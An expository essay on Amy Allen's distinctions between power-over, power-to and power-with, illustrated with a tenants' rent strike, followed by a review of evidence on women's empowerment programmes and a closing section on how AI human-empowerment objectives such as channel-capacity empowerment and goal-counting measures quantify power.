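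Power-over is not always domination. A basketball coach decides who plays, in which position, and what happens at practice, but she normally does this to help her players improve. Allen concluded that power-over becomes domination when it disadvantages the people whose choices it constrains.

Allen defined power-to as an individual's ability to achieve one or more of her ends. She treated "empowerment" as roughly a synonym, although many feminist and development writers use the word for the process by which people gain such abilities. Resistance is one use of power-to, in which the person's ends serve to challenge or subvert domination. People can also dominate others by using their power-to.

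Power-with is "the ability of a collectivity to act together" for ends its members have agreed on. Allen derived it from Arendt's idea of acting in concert. Solidarity is power-with whose agreed end is to challenge and ultimately overturn a system of domination.

Allen regarded these as features of power that we can distinguish in one situation, not as separate types, so calling them three kinds of power is slightly misleading. Her example was the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the United States Constitution. Each campaigner used her own abilities, together they pursued an agreed goal, and if they had won, they would have constrained the choices of people who wanted to discriminate against women.

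### What the tenants lose with each term

Suppose the ten tenants are silent because the landlord evicted the last person who complained. An adviser who thinks only about what people can do, alone or together, finds ten capable adults who have one another's phone numbers and have never gone on strike. She may conclude that they lack confidence and offer them a course in public speaking. She will not find out about the eviction unless she asks what the landlord can do to them.

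An adviser who ignores individual abilities will make a different mistake. He will assume that the association needs to persuade any six of the ten households, but only five can withhold rent. A city agency pays the landlord directly for four of the others. In the fifth, the woman who comes to every meeting cannot withhold the rent because her husband pays it from his account. The strike will therefore fail however well the members get on. The adviser will also overlook a tenant who resists on her own by calling the building inspector.

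If we leave out power-with, we can still list each tenant's power to withhold rent and the landlord's power to evict any tenant who does so alone. But the list would be the same whether or not the tenants keep their promises to one another, even though they are likely to get a new roof only if they do.

Pansardi and Bindi describe a study by Sutherland and Feltey (2017) that used these distinctions to examine how Hollywood films portray women. Women from minority groups appeared less often than middle-class women and were more likely to respond to domination with power-over than with power-to or power-with. The researchers would have missed this pattern in their responses if they had asked only whether the female characters were powerful.

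### Solidarity among people who differ

Allen wanted her account of solidarity to resolve a dilemma for feminists, which Zheng (2022) explains in *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*. A movement based on an experience that all women supposedly share will leave out women whose lives are different, who are often the most vulnerable. But if the movement gives up the category "women", its members may no longer see that they have a common cause.

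Arendt offered a solution because she thought power arises among people who differ. On Allen's account, the members of a movement need to agree on a goal, listen to one another and do their share, but they do not need to be alike. The retired electrician may dislike the young mother's politics, and the people on the ground floor may never have had a leak, but they can all still agree to get the roof mended and to withhold June's rent.

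A shared identity can even work against people who have it. In 1991 Anita Hill testified that Clarence Thomas, a nominee to the US Supreme Court, had repeatedly sexually harassed her. Both are Black. Thomas called his hearing a "high-tech lynching", and Zheng says this rallied racial solidarity behind him at Hill's expense. If solidarity means acting together against domination, as Allen proposed, an appeal to shared race is not enough. Thomas's supporters would have had to say what domination they were opposing, and Hill could have replied that her testimony was about domination too.

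The tenants all have the same landlord and would all gain something from a sound building. Members of a large movement may not share interests in this way. A woman who employs a cleaner, for example, gains from low wages for cleaners. Allen's account allows for solidarity between the two women if they agree on an end, but it does not explain why they would agree. The cleaner might reasonably refuse to join unless the movement also campaigned for better pay for cleaners, which would cost her employer money.

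Zheng thinks Allen said too little about how solidarity brings about change. She adds that powerless people have two sources of strength: their numbers, and the fact that the powerful need their labour, money, votes or obedience. Being needed can be enough even without large numbers. For example, a 35-day shutdown of the United States government ended within hours of ten air traffic controllers calling in sick. In the tenants' case, the landlord can apparently do without rent from five tenants but not from six.

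She also distinguishes mobilising, which brings people out for a march or a petition, from organising, which builds a lasting association and recruits people who were not already committed. Organising works best in a limited setting such as a workplace or an apartment building, and she lists rent strikes among its victories. An Arizona teacher who took part in the 2018 strikes recalled that teachers used to do their jobs and go home, but afterwards felt they were "in it together". Zheng argues from such cases that loyalty between members results from acting together, rather than causing it.

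If she is right, this helps Allen, because people will not need to feel a bond before they start. But the teachers had won, and people who have been through a failed strike may trust one another less afterwards. An organiser who asks them to strike again will have to deal with that.

### Whether power-with is just a group's power-to

Allen chose to restrict the term power-to to individuals, so on her definitions a group cannot have it. But she defined power in general as the capacity of an actor "or set of actors" to act, and people naturally say that six tenants have the power to get their roof mended. On that usage, power-with could simply be a group's power-to.

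But a group can have the ability to do something without its members having agreed on anything. An army of conscripts, most of whom would desert if they could, may be able to take a town because its officers have power over them. A group of volunteers may have the same ability because they all want to take the town, but only the volunteers have power-with.

Power-with is group power-to that rests on the members' agreement. It deserves its own name because group power that rests on coercion fails for different reasons. Conscripts stop fighting when their officers lose control of them, while volunteers stop when they no longer believe in the aim or in one another. An association that begins to fine members who leave a strike is moving from agreement to coercion, even if the number of strikers stays the same.

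People can jointly bring about a result without having the ability to do so reliably. If six tenants happen to lose their jobs in the same month and cannot pay rent, the landlord may respond by mending the roof. The tenants would get the repair they wanted, but they could not bring about the same result again next winter.

Allen also said that power-with presupposes power-to, because the members of a group must be able to attain ends as individuals. This is true if it means that each member must be able to do her part, but she need not be able to achieve the group's goal alone. A tenant in a rent strike has to be able to withhold her own rent, but she does not have to be able to get the roof mended by herself, and if she could, she would not need the others.

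### Whether power-over is a kind of power-to

Like Parietti after her, Allen held that power-over always presupposes power-to, so she called power-to the most basic of the three kinds. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she places herself with the later Lukes among those who treat power-over as derived from power-to. She expected readers to say that she had joined the empowerment theorists, and she answered that those theorists had mistaken one part of power for the whole, whereas she was adding the other parts.

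This claim is in some tension with her definitions. Power-to is the ability to attain an end, but Allen said that people can exercise power over others while intending not to. Suppose the landlord sincerely tells his tenants that he will never evict anyone for complaining. They have heard this from landlords before, so they stay silent. He constrains their choices while trying to do the opposite, so his power over them is not an ability to attain his end.

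Allen could use her broader definition of power as a capacity to act. The tenants fear this landlord because he is able to evict them, whatever he intends. Power-over would then still include an ability, though not always an ability to get what one wants. But it is still odd to say that he is exercising power when he is doing his best not to. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, whom Allen's entry discusses, separates wrongs that people commit from wrongs that lie in social arrangements, and wants to distinguish people who abuse their power from those who are privileged but do not exploit their position. This distinction lets us say that the law on evictions, rather than this landlord, silences the tenants.

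Pitkin and Wartenberg thought power-to and power-over were different concepts. According to Pansardi's *Power to and power over* (2012), the usual reason is that power-over is a relation between people, while power-to is a disposition of one agent. A woman who can swim could do so even if nobody else existed, but a landlord must have tenants to have power over them.

Pansardi replied that power-to is also a matter of social relations. She started from Morriss's distinction between ability and "ableness". A person's abilities include whatever she could do under the right conditions, while her ableness covers only what she can do in the conditions she is in. A pianist with no piano has the ability to play but not the ableness. Pansardi thought that questions about people's power in society are about ableness, which depends partly on what other people do and want.

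Suppose a tenant can have a hot bath at seven because none of her neighbours wants one then. Some theorists would call this luck, since she would go without if the neighbours changed their minds. On their view, she has the power to get her bath only to the extent that she would get it whatever her neighbours preferred. And if she could get it even against their wishes, she would have power over them. Pansardi therefore concluded that power-to and power-over describe the same social facts and are two aspects of one concept.

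The argument is convincing about the roof. Six tenants have the power to get it mended because they have power over the landlord, and it would be strange to count these as two separate powers. The argument is less convincing about the bath, because although the tenant depends on her neighbours' habits, people depend on one another in nearly everything they do. Even the landlord needs judges and locksmiths to help him evict people. If such dependence made every ability a matter of luck, hardly anyone would have any power.

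In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss accepted that people depend on one another as much as she said, but he thought this was a fact about society, not about the concept of power. This dependence explains why people have the abilities they have, but power can still be an ability. He also wanted a narrower idea of power-over and more terms for the ways people affect one another. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) judged the exchange inconclusive and looked for a position between the two sides.

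In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) includes other people in the description of an ability. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, summarises the account as having four places: an agent, a type of outcome, the people who assist the agent, and the people whose resistance the agent can overcome. In the tenants' case, one striker has the power to get the roof mended with the help of five others and despite the landlord. This description is useful because it shows what her power depends on, but it treats power-with as something one person has with other people's help, whereas Allen thought that the group has it.

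By 2021 many writers had stopped arguing about which idea captured the real meaning of power. Pansardi and Bindi concluded from their review of recent work that power-over, power-to and power-with had "crystallized" into three separate concepts. Nine years earlier, Pansardi had argued that power-over and power-to were one thing. The two claims are compatible because the review describes how scholars use the terms, and scholars may keep using two terms for two aspects of one thing.

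Most of this debate leaves Allen's position intact, because she needs the three terms to pick out different things in a situation, and they do. Six neighbours who carry a boiler downstairs have power-with but no power over anybody, while the six who strike have both. Calling these concepts, aspects or features doesn't change which kinds of power the neighbours have. It does matter that a description of what someone can do may leave out the burden on other people. "She can get the flat repainted" is true of a tenant who owns a brush and of one who can frighten her nephew into doing the work.

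### Acting together to dominate

The city's landlords who agreed never to rent to a striker are able to act together for an agreed end, so they have power-with. Allen accepted this kind of result. Her own example was a military group that unjustly imposes martial law and keeps its dominant position because its members act together. (The example works only if enough of the soldiers agree with the aim. If they are all conscripts who obey out of fear, the power-with belongs to the officers.)

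Here she departed from Arendt, who thought power was legitimate by its nature. Zheng explains that, for Allen, the members of a group can be receptive and reciprocal toward one another and use the power this gives them to oppress outsiders. "Power-with" therefore describes people's ability to act together for an end they agree on, without settling whether they should.

"Solidarity" is different because its definition refers to domination, and calling something domination criticises it. Zheng lists Allen among those whose notion is evaluatively neutral, but soon afterwards says that solidarity is legitimate by definition on Allen's account. The first description is true of power-with, and the second is roughly true of solidarity. Landlords who campaign against rent control may say that the city dominates them. On Allen's definition they have solidarity only if they are right, so anyone who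 uses the word for them has taken their side. A historian comparing their campaign with the tenants' would do better to say that both groups have power-with.

Allen's definition of domination causes a more serious difficulty. In 1999 she said that power-over is domination when it works to the other person's disadvantage. A rent strike constrains the landlord's choices and costs him money, so under this definition the strikers dominate him. Pansardi noticed in 2012 that some resistance fits Allen's definition of domination. If the coach benches a weak player all season so that the team can win, she also constrains the player to the player's disadvantage, but few people would call that domination.

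Allen's encyclopedia entry, which she revised in 2021, avoids this by using "domination" for power-over that is unjust or oppressive. The strikers then do not dominate the landlord if all they want is the dry building he owes them. They might if they used the strike to live rent-free permanently. But we now need a view about what landlords and tenants owe each other before we can say who dominates whom. Pansardi and Bindi note that Allen differs from other writers by mixing descriptive and normative elements. It would be clearer to keep power-over, power-to and power-with descriptive, and to leave moral judgements to the narrower terms.

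Domination can also occur inside a group. Haugaard, in *Concerted Power Over*, objected that Allen had linked acting in concert only with power-to and power-with, when it also includes power-over. In his example, reported by Pansardi and Bindi, the losers of an election comply with a result they did not want, but in a well-balanced democracy they may win next time. If they are a permanent minority, they are dominated. The ground-floor tenants risk this if the association votes every year to spend its money on the upper floors. They are members and vote each time, but the others always decide the outcome. Allen, Forst and colleagues returned to these three terms in 2021, in a debate with Haugaard over his book *The Four Dimensions of Power*.

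Solidarity against one kind of domination can also leave another kind in place, or strengthen it. In an interview with Striewski, *Problematising Genealogy is to History what Psychoanalysis is to the Practical Self-Relation*, Allen said that a person can be oppressed because of her gender and also dominant because of her race or class, and that critics are involved in the relations they criticise. The second edition of *The Power of Feminist Theory* (Allen, 2025) adds material on intersectionality and on homonationalism, a term for nationalism that presents tolerance of gay people as proof of a country's superiority over others. It also discusses objections that Black feminists, postcolonial theorists and Marxists raised against the thinkers she relies on.

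Zheng responds to such cases by defining solidarity more narrowly. Allen allows for separate solidarities against patriarchy, white supremacy or capitalist exploitation, whereas Zheng reserves "solidarity from below" for efforts to change the whole interlocking system. This excludes movements that free some people at the expense of others. It may also exclude nearly every rent strike, since most tenants want repairs rather than a change to the whole system.

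Suppose the landlord offers to mend the roof if the association stops asking about the family in the basement, who have no lease and do not come to meetings. Before the offer, the tenants had solidarity in Allen's sense if they aimed to end his domination of the building and not just to get a repair. If they accept, the roof will be mended and the association will work as well as before, but the landlord will find it easier to mistreat the family. Somebody would have to ask the family to learn this, because asking the members how they treat one another or whether they got what they agreed on would not reveal it.

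## What happened when empowerment became a policy goal

While Allen was working out her three terms, governments and aid agencies were funding programmes to empower women. Brody, De Hoop and colleagues (2015), in *Economic Self-Help Group Programs for Improving Women's Empowerment*, trace the idea to grassroots movements such as the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), which grew out of garment workers' meetings in a park in Gujarat, India. United Nations conferences in Cairo in 1994 and Beijing in 1995 made women's empowerment an aim of international policy, and in 2000 it became one of the Millennium Development Goals. Researchers have since evaluated many of the programmes, so there is some evidence on whether supporting groups achieves anything that giving money to individuals does not.

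### How development workers used the terms

Jo Rowlands studied two women's programmes in Honduras for her book *Questioning Empowerment* (1997). She used the terms power-over, power-to and power-with, and added "power from within". She looked separately at how each woman saw herself, at her close relationships, and at what the women did together. A woman may gain power in one of these areas without gaining it in another, for example if she speaks up at meetings but still needs her husband's permission to attend them.

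Lisa VeneKlasen and Valerie Miller brought the same vocabulary to campaigners in their handbook *A New Weave of Power, People and Politics* (2002). By "power within" they meant the confidence and self-esteem people gain when they understand their situation and see that they could change it. A tenant who thinks the leaking roof is her own fault lacks it. They also turned the ideas of Lukes and the political sociologist John Gaventa into practical advice, such as organising people whose complaints never reach the agenda. Robert Chambers, a leading advocate of participatory development, later added a "power to empower". He thought people with power should admit it and use it to help others, which is close to Held's view.

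In 1999 the economist Naila Kabeer gave the definition of empowerment that evaluators cite most: growth in people's ability to make "strategic life choices" where they had previously lacked that ability. She divided it into resources, agency and achievements. If a tenant's roof leaks, her savings are a resource, her decision to withhold rent is agency, and a dry flat is an achievement. An evaluator who measures only one of these can easily be misled, because her husband may control the savings, and the landlord may mend the roof for reasons unrelated to her decision.

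By then some of the people who had promoted the word were unhappy with how it had been adopted. Srilatha Batliwala, an Indian activist and researcher, complained in "Taking the Power Out of Empowerment" (2007) that a collective, political idea had been reduced in India to loans and reserved seats on councils. The anthropologist Andrea Cornwall called the result "empowerment lite". India's five-year plan for 1997 to 2002 made self-help groups a core strategy for empowering women, but Brody and colleagues cite critics who found that in practice the groups often concentrated on savings and credit. McGee and Pettit add in *Power and empowerment* (2019) that if we see power only as something free agents choose to use, we overlook the norms that limit what people think possible.

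Caputi made a similar complaint about the "power feminists" of the 1990s. In *Feminism and Power* (2013), she drew on the philosopher Theodor Adorno to argue that feminists who prize individual success and control adopt the competitive values they should be questioning, and so have little to offer women who are vulnerable or who lose.

### Money for individual women

Microcredit programmes make small loans, usually without collateral and mostly to women. In 2015 the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published six randomised trials of microcredit together, from Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. In Bosnia the researchers randomly offered loans to some applicants whom the lender would normally have turned down. Elsewhere they chose at random which neighbourhoods or villages would get access to loans, and later surveyed households in both those places and the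 ones left out. This design can separate the effects of access to credit from differences between people who borrow and people who don't.

Four of the trials measured women's say in household decisions. Three found no effect, and the Mexican trial found a small increase. *Microcredit*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials, also reports no average gain in women's empowerment, but it reports that the loans gave households more freedom in managing their money. *Evidence on Microcredit*, published by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that the US Agency for International Development cited the six trials in 2018 when it moved away from traditional microfinance.

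These averages could hide larger effects on the women who borrowed. In the Indian trial, the lender entered half of 104 neighbourhoods in Hyderabad, but households there became only eight or nine percentage points more likely to have a microcredit loan. If the loan had raised each additional borrower's decision-making score by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), the neighbourhood average would have risen by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Brody and colleagues put the measured effect at 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.05, so the trial cannot rule out a gain of half a standard deviation for borrowers. But it is evidence against the hope that opening a branch would change the position of women in the neighbourhood generally.

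The loans were also partly collective, since the Hyderabad lender had women borrow in groups and answer for one another's debts. In Mongolia, researchers randomly assigned villages to individual loans, group loans or no loans. Households in the group-loan villages ate better and were more likely to own a business, while individual loans had no clear effect on either. The researchers suspected that group members kept one another from spending the money on other things. If so, the group helped because its members had some power over each other. The Mongolian trial was not one of the four that measured women's decisions.

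A later trial shows that resources given to individuals can do more when they change who controls the money. *On Her Own Account* (Field, Pande and colleagues, 2021) studied women in Madhya Pradesh, in central India, where the government offered paid jobs on public works but usually sent a woman's wages to her husband's account. Some women got their own accounts. Others, in villages chosen at random, also got training and had their wages paid directly into those accounts. These women did more paid work than those who got only accounts, in private jobs as well as public ones, and three years later had more liberal views about women working. They did this without forming a group. But the programme also took away one of the husband's means of control, so the result is better evidence for giving women secure control of their wages than for lending them money.

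### Self-help groups

A self-help group in India usually consists of ten to twenty women who save together and lend to one another from the common fund. In 2009 one Indian scheme that linked such groups to banks covered about 86 million poor households. Brody and colleagues reviewed 23 quantitative studies of self-help groups, mostly in South Asia, and 11 qualitative ones, for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. They measured economic empowerment mainly by a woman's say in decisions about spending and borrowing. These are their pooled results, in standard deviations:

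| Studies pooled | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four randomised trials | 0.22 | −0.01 to 0.44 |
| Three non-randomised studies with a high risk of selection bias | 0.65 | 0.33 to 0.98 |
| The four trials and three better non-randomised studies | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Of these seven, five of groups with training | 0.26 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
| Of these seven, two of groups without training | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.16 |

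Selection bias arises when the women who join differ from those who don't in ways that also affect the result, such as being bolder to begin with. The studies most open to this bias found effects three times as large as the trials did. Only three of the 23 studies had a low risk of it. The more careful estimate, 0.18 standard deviations, would move a woman from the 50th percentile to about the 57th, if scores follow a bell curve.

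The last two rows suggest that groups achieve little when all they do is save and borrow. But only two studies looked at groups without training, and one of them was the Hyderabad microcredit trial, which the review counts as a study of self-help groups. Comparing the six microcredit trials with this review therefore counts that trial on both sides. The studies also rarely explained what the training covered.

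The evidence on "power within" is contradictory. Two studies that asked women about self-confidence or control over their lives found no clear effect, but women in interviews often said they had become bolder. One had learned to speak in front of five people "without shivering". The survey questions may have been too crude to detect this change, or the interviewers may have met mainly women who had stayed because the group suited them. A study in the Indian state of Orissa found that members in conservative areas were much less happy than similar women who had not joined. The researchers thought that neighbours punished members for acting independently. Members also reported that the poorest women were less likely to join.

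The review provides little evidence about power-with. It measured what happened to individual women and left out collective results such as a change in inheritance law. Brody and colleagues had also planned to include groups that women started themselves, but outside agencies had set up every group in the studies they found.

### Women's groups in village politics

Soledad Artiz Prillaman, a political scientist, asked why women in rural Madhya Pradesh take so little part in politics. Differences in education, employment, free time, voluntary activity and civic skills left 86 percent of the gap in participation between men and women unexplained. Many things could account for the rest, and she suspected that one was women's lack of contact with other women.

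Prillaman (2017), in *Strength in Numbers*, tested this with a natural experiment. The Indian organisation Pradan set up self-help groups only in villages that its staff could reach in a day's travel, on average within 30 kilometres of a field office. She compared 76 villages with Pradan groups to 76 similar villages outside that range, using answers from 2,152 women. Group members were about twice as likely to attend the village assembly or make a claim on the village's elected head. The groups had little effect on the women's position at home or on their finances, and income was unrelated to political participation.

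Prillaman's explanation is that men usually deal with the village council on behalf of the whole household, so women seldom discover what they want in common. For many members, the savings meeting is the only time they leave home without a man. After doing the accounts, the women talk, and some groups begin to make demands. In Kesla, where women had organised, they made more than 1,900 applications for government services, and over 70 percent succeeded. In neighbouring Ghoda Dongri, only 9 percent of women had ever contacted their local leader. Prillaman chose these two places for their striking contrast, so they illustrate her argument but don't test it.

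The study's main weakness is that women chose whether to join the groups. In the Pradan villages Prillaman surveyed members, while in the others she surveyed married or previously married women in general. To address this, she matched the women on age, education, land and caste, and returned to 40 percent of the Pradan villages to survey non-members too. Her interviews suggested that women joined because they needed credit, and that they had not been political before joining. The result is credible, but it would be more secure if a lottery had decided which villages got groups.

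In national surveys, 6 to 11 percent of women, depending on caste, attend public meetings, compared with 25 to 33 percent of men. Doubling women's attendance everywhere would still leave it below men's. The Stanford King Center on Global Development's *Soledad Artiz Prillaman on helping women discover community—and their political voice* also says that the groups narrow the gap without closing it.

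In *The Patriarchal Political Order*, a review of Prillaman's later book, Chowdhury (2025) reports that the effects were larger where groups also discussed women's shared experience of exclusion. Women who had this training also reported a backlash from men. Chowdhury notes that group members usually come from the same ethnic group, so their solidarity may not extend to other women in the village. In *When and how do women participate in politics in Bihar?*, Prillaman and Phillips (2021) found that self-help group membership could not fully explain where women in the state vote less than men. But voting differs from speaking at an assembly, because men may want the women of their household to vote and add to its influence.

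### Feminist movements and laws on violence

Mala Htun and Laurel Weldon studied action on a much larger scale in "The Civic Origins of Progressive Policy Change" (2012). They scored how fully governments in 70 countries had responded to violence against women in 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005, counting measures such as shelters, law reform and police training. The strength of feminist movements that were independent of parties and the state predicted these policies better than national wealth, left-wing parties or the number of women in parliament did.

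Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing solidarity in Allen's sense, since the movements aimed to end a form of domination and the result was one no woman could have brought about alone. But nobody can assign feminist movements to countries at random. A free press might encourage both movements and reform, and a government that pays for shelters may strengthen the movement that asked for them. Htun and Weldon accounted for several rival explanations, which makes theirs more plausible but doesn't prove it. They also measured policies, not how much violence women suffered.

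### Whether the group makes the difference

The microcredit trials and Prillaman's study focused on different outcomes, so they don't show that groups do more than money. The trials measured who makes decisions at home, while Prillaman's clearest result is about who goes to public meetings. Her groups, like microcredit, changed little at home. The best evidence that groups affect household decisions is the modest effect in the Campbell review, which is hard to separate from that of the training.

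Pradan's groups also provided savings and loans. An experiment could better separate the effects of the meetings and the loans by randomly assigning villages to loans only, meetings only, both or neither, and then counting the women at each village's assembly.

Meetings might also work by making each woman more able. Prillaman gives three explanations for her result: the women could act together, they passed on information, and they practised speaking. Information and practice give a woman power-to, which she keeps if she moves to a village that has no group. If she still goes to the assembly there, her old group taught her something lasting, but if she stops despite knowing as much as before, she has lost power-with. None of these studies followed women who moved.

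The experiments therefore give only moderate support to the claim that groups achieve something individual resources do not, and mainly for action in public. We would expect this pattern, because a woman can decide what to spend on food without her neighbours, but an official can ignore one applicant more easily than forty.

### People who choose their own subordination

Suppose a woman uses the income from her first loan to stop working in the fields and stay indoors, because her neighbours respect families whose women keep out of sight. She has more options than before, so any measure that only counts options, including one built into an AI system, would record an improvement. Yet she now depends more on her husband. The philosopher Serene Khader discussed this problem in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) and in a later essay on microcredit, "Empowerment Through Self-Subordination?".

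The woman may be making a sensible bargain. Crooked Timber's *New Work on Gender and Development*, a discussion of Prillaman's book, points out that a woman who serves the interests of stronger members of her household may protect her access to what the household provides, including safety from violence. Khader rejects the common view that oppression has left such women unable to think for themselves. She argues that many of them reason well about bad options, and worries that helpers who assume otherwise will feel entitled to overrule them.

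Khader instead looks at what a person prefers and how she came to prefer it. A preference calls for concern if it conflicts with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for her flourishing, and she would probably give it up in better ones. A nun with money, education and the freedom to leave may choose obedience without meeting these criteria. When a preference does meet them, Khader wants development workers to discuss it with the woman and improve her conditions, without forcing her to change. She also distinguishes a woman's ability to secure her own welfare from her ability to challenge sexist norms. The woman who stays indoors may have gained the first but not the second, so evaluators should report the two separately.

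Someone still has to say what flourishing is, which was also a difficulty for Held. Khader proposes that people from different cultures work out a minimal account together, general enough to allow many ways of life. This is a safeguard only if the women concerned can reject what the agency proposes. It is also hard to know what someone would want in better conditions, although a trial can sometimes provide a clue. In Madhya Pradesh, women took more paid work once their wages were paid into their own accounts, so they had not stayed out of such work simply by choice.

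A tenant who offers to clean the landlord's stairs for free so that he will fix her ceiling first presents the same problem. If an adviser asks her when no one else is withholding rent, she may say she prefers this to a rent strike. The adviser shouldn't conclude that she is confused, because a tenant who strikes alone loses her home. But the adviser should ask her again if five neighbours have already withheld their June rent and given it to someone for safekeeping, because her answer might then be different.

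## What AI objectives for human empowerment measure

Engineers who train an AI system to empower people need a score that a computer can calculate many thousands of times without interviewing anyone. A human-empowerment objective rewards the system for increasing some measure of what people can do. Much of the existing work uses channel-capacity empowerment, the maximum information an agent's actions can carry about the future states they lead to. A newer proposal counts the goals each person could attain. Both measures treat power as a capacity, and neither requires the system to know what anyone wants.

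### Two doors

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a measure of control that would apply to any creature or machine that senses and acts, without needing a separate reward for each case. They borrowed the idea of capacity from communication theory, treating an agent's actions as messages and what happens afterwards as the signal that arrives.

Suppose a woman stands in a corridor with two doors, one to a kitchen and one to a bedroom. Anyone who later finds her in the kitchen knows which door she chose. Her choice had two possible values and the outcome reveals it completely, so it carries one bit of information. Four doors to four rooms would give her two bits, and eight would give her three. If both doors led to the kitchen, nobody could tell from the outcome which one she had taken, and her empowerment would be 0 bits. In symbols,

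E = max I(A; S′)

where A is her action, S′ is the state that follows, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one tells us on average about the other. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose between the doors. Here she would have to take each door half the time, but this is only a device for scoring the corridor, and nobody expects her to wander about at random.

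Unreliable doors reduce the score. If a faulty partition sends her into the wrong room one time in ten, her score is 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, her score is zero. If it sends her into the wrong room every time, her score is a full bit again, because her choice still determines where she ends up.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that the measure covers both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. If the two rooms were dark and she couldn't tell them apart, she would have no empowerment under this original definition. Later work on assistants mostly uses future states of the world instead of what the person senses.

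Other people enter the calculation mainly through their effect on the outcome. A flatmate who locks doors at random makes the result of the woman's choice less certain. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that interacting with an unpredictable agent lowers one's own empowerment, so simulated agents that maximised their empowerment avoided one another. Avoidance is sensible for people passing in a corridor, but the tenants have to deal with one another to get their roof mended.

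Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, found that a related measure also correlated with how well these AI agents did at text games and web tasks. One theoretical reason to expect this is that more empowerment guarantees more reward on average if rewards are spread evenly over all possible states. A tenant's wants are not spread evenly, because she cares a great deal about whether the roof leaks and very little about which way the bins face.

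### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest the next piece of a computer program. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong about what they wanted. The researchers therefore trained the assistant to write what is obvious and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

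The method needs only finished programs. The researchers cut each program at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely each possible continuation was, given the code so far. They took the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, about 80 percent in the simulations, and trained the assistant to produce that text and then stop.

Uncertainty about a programmer's next words limits the empowerment in typing them, because the information those words carry about the later program can't exceed that uncertainty. Typing a predictable line therefore exercises very little empowerment, and the assistant may as well type it. But an unpredictable choice isn't necessarily important. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does.

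An assistant that applied the same principle to helping a tenant write to her landlord would fill in the address, the date and the flat number. It would stop at the sentence where she has to decide whether to ask for a repair or threaten to withhold rent.

In the simulated tests, a language model stood in for the programmer and could accept or reject each suggestion. Its success rate on hard problems was on average 192 percent higher with the trained assistants than with an assistant trained by a more ordinary method. The same language model also wrote the "human" programs in the training data, so this part of the work involved no people.

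Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each spent 15 minutes with an assistant trained by the new method and 15 minutes with an untrained one that kept its suggestions short. Fourteen of them (78 percent) said they would rather use the trained assistant. Ellis and colleagues give a p-value of 0.015 for this result, though a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Participants accepted 8.08 percent of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18 percent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained one. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted roughly 17 from it and 21 from the other. They apparently preferred it because it interrupted them less.

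This is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but weaker evidence that the assistant made them more powerful. To apply the test for a strong helper that Held's account suggested, we would also want to know what the programmers could write once they no longer had the assistant.

### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear meaning in terms of attaining goals, which they regard as a central part of power. They define their alternative in three formulas. It assumes that the AI system has a model of how the world works and of how people behave when pursuing a given goal. The system does not try to work out which goals people have.

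A goal here is simply a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the roof is sound. For each possible goal g, the first formula gives the chance C that a person would attain it if she pursued it:

- C = 1 if the goal is already attained.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average of C over the states that may come next.
- C = 0 if the story ends without the goal being attained.

The discount γ is slightly below 1 because people may stop caring about a goal that takes too long. With γ at 0.9, a goal a person is certain to reach in three steps counts as 0.73. Without discounting, C is the probability of success.

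That probability depends on what the person would actually do, including her mistakes. If the two doors are unlabelled, the woman reaches the room she wants half the time, whether it is the kitchen or the bedroom. Labels raise both probabilities to 1. Her channel capacity is one bit with or without labels, because it depends on what her actions could bring about, not on whether she knows which action to take. Heitzig and Potham's approach is better here because it counts the benefit of telling people things, which is a large part of what a useful assistant does.

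The second formula combines the chances into one person's power:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … )

with one term for every possible goal. If she can choose among k goals and be sure of attaining whichever she picks, she has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ has to be greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the proposal, illustrate this with coin tosses. Suppose a coin behind each door decides between two further rooms, so that there are four rooms and she can reach any one of them with chance 0.5. With an exponent of 1 the sum is 2 and she has one bit, the same as with two dependable doors. With an exponent of 2 the sum is only 1 and she has 0 bits.

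Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of this formula from axioms, for example that relabelling the goals changes nothing and that a goal the person can't reach adds nothing. They recommend an exponent of 2 mainly for symmetry. With that exponent, a person who controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits of power, and a person has minus log₂ k bits if the outcome is picked at random whatever she does. Someone who wanted to weigh reliability differently could reasonably choose another exponent. In the full scheme, however, power never falls below zero, because every state, including the present one, has to satisfy at least one possible goal.

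The result also depends on how finely the list divides goals. If it distinguishes forty colours of roof tile, a tenant who may pick the colour has 5.3 bits, while one who may decide only whether to have a roof has one bit. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest counting each possible state, or each possible course of events, as one goal. This prevents anyone from tampering with the list directly, but whoever builds the model still decides which states to distinguish.

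### Influence over things nobody wants

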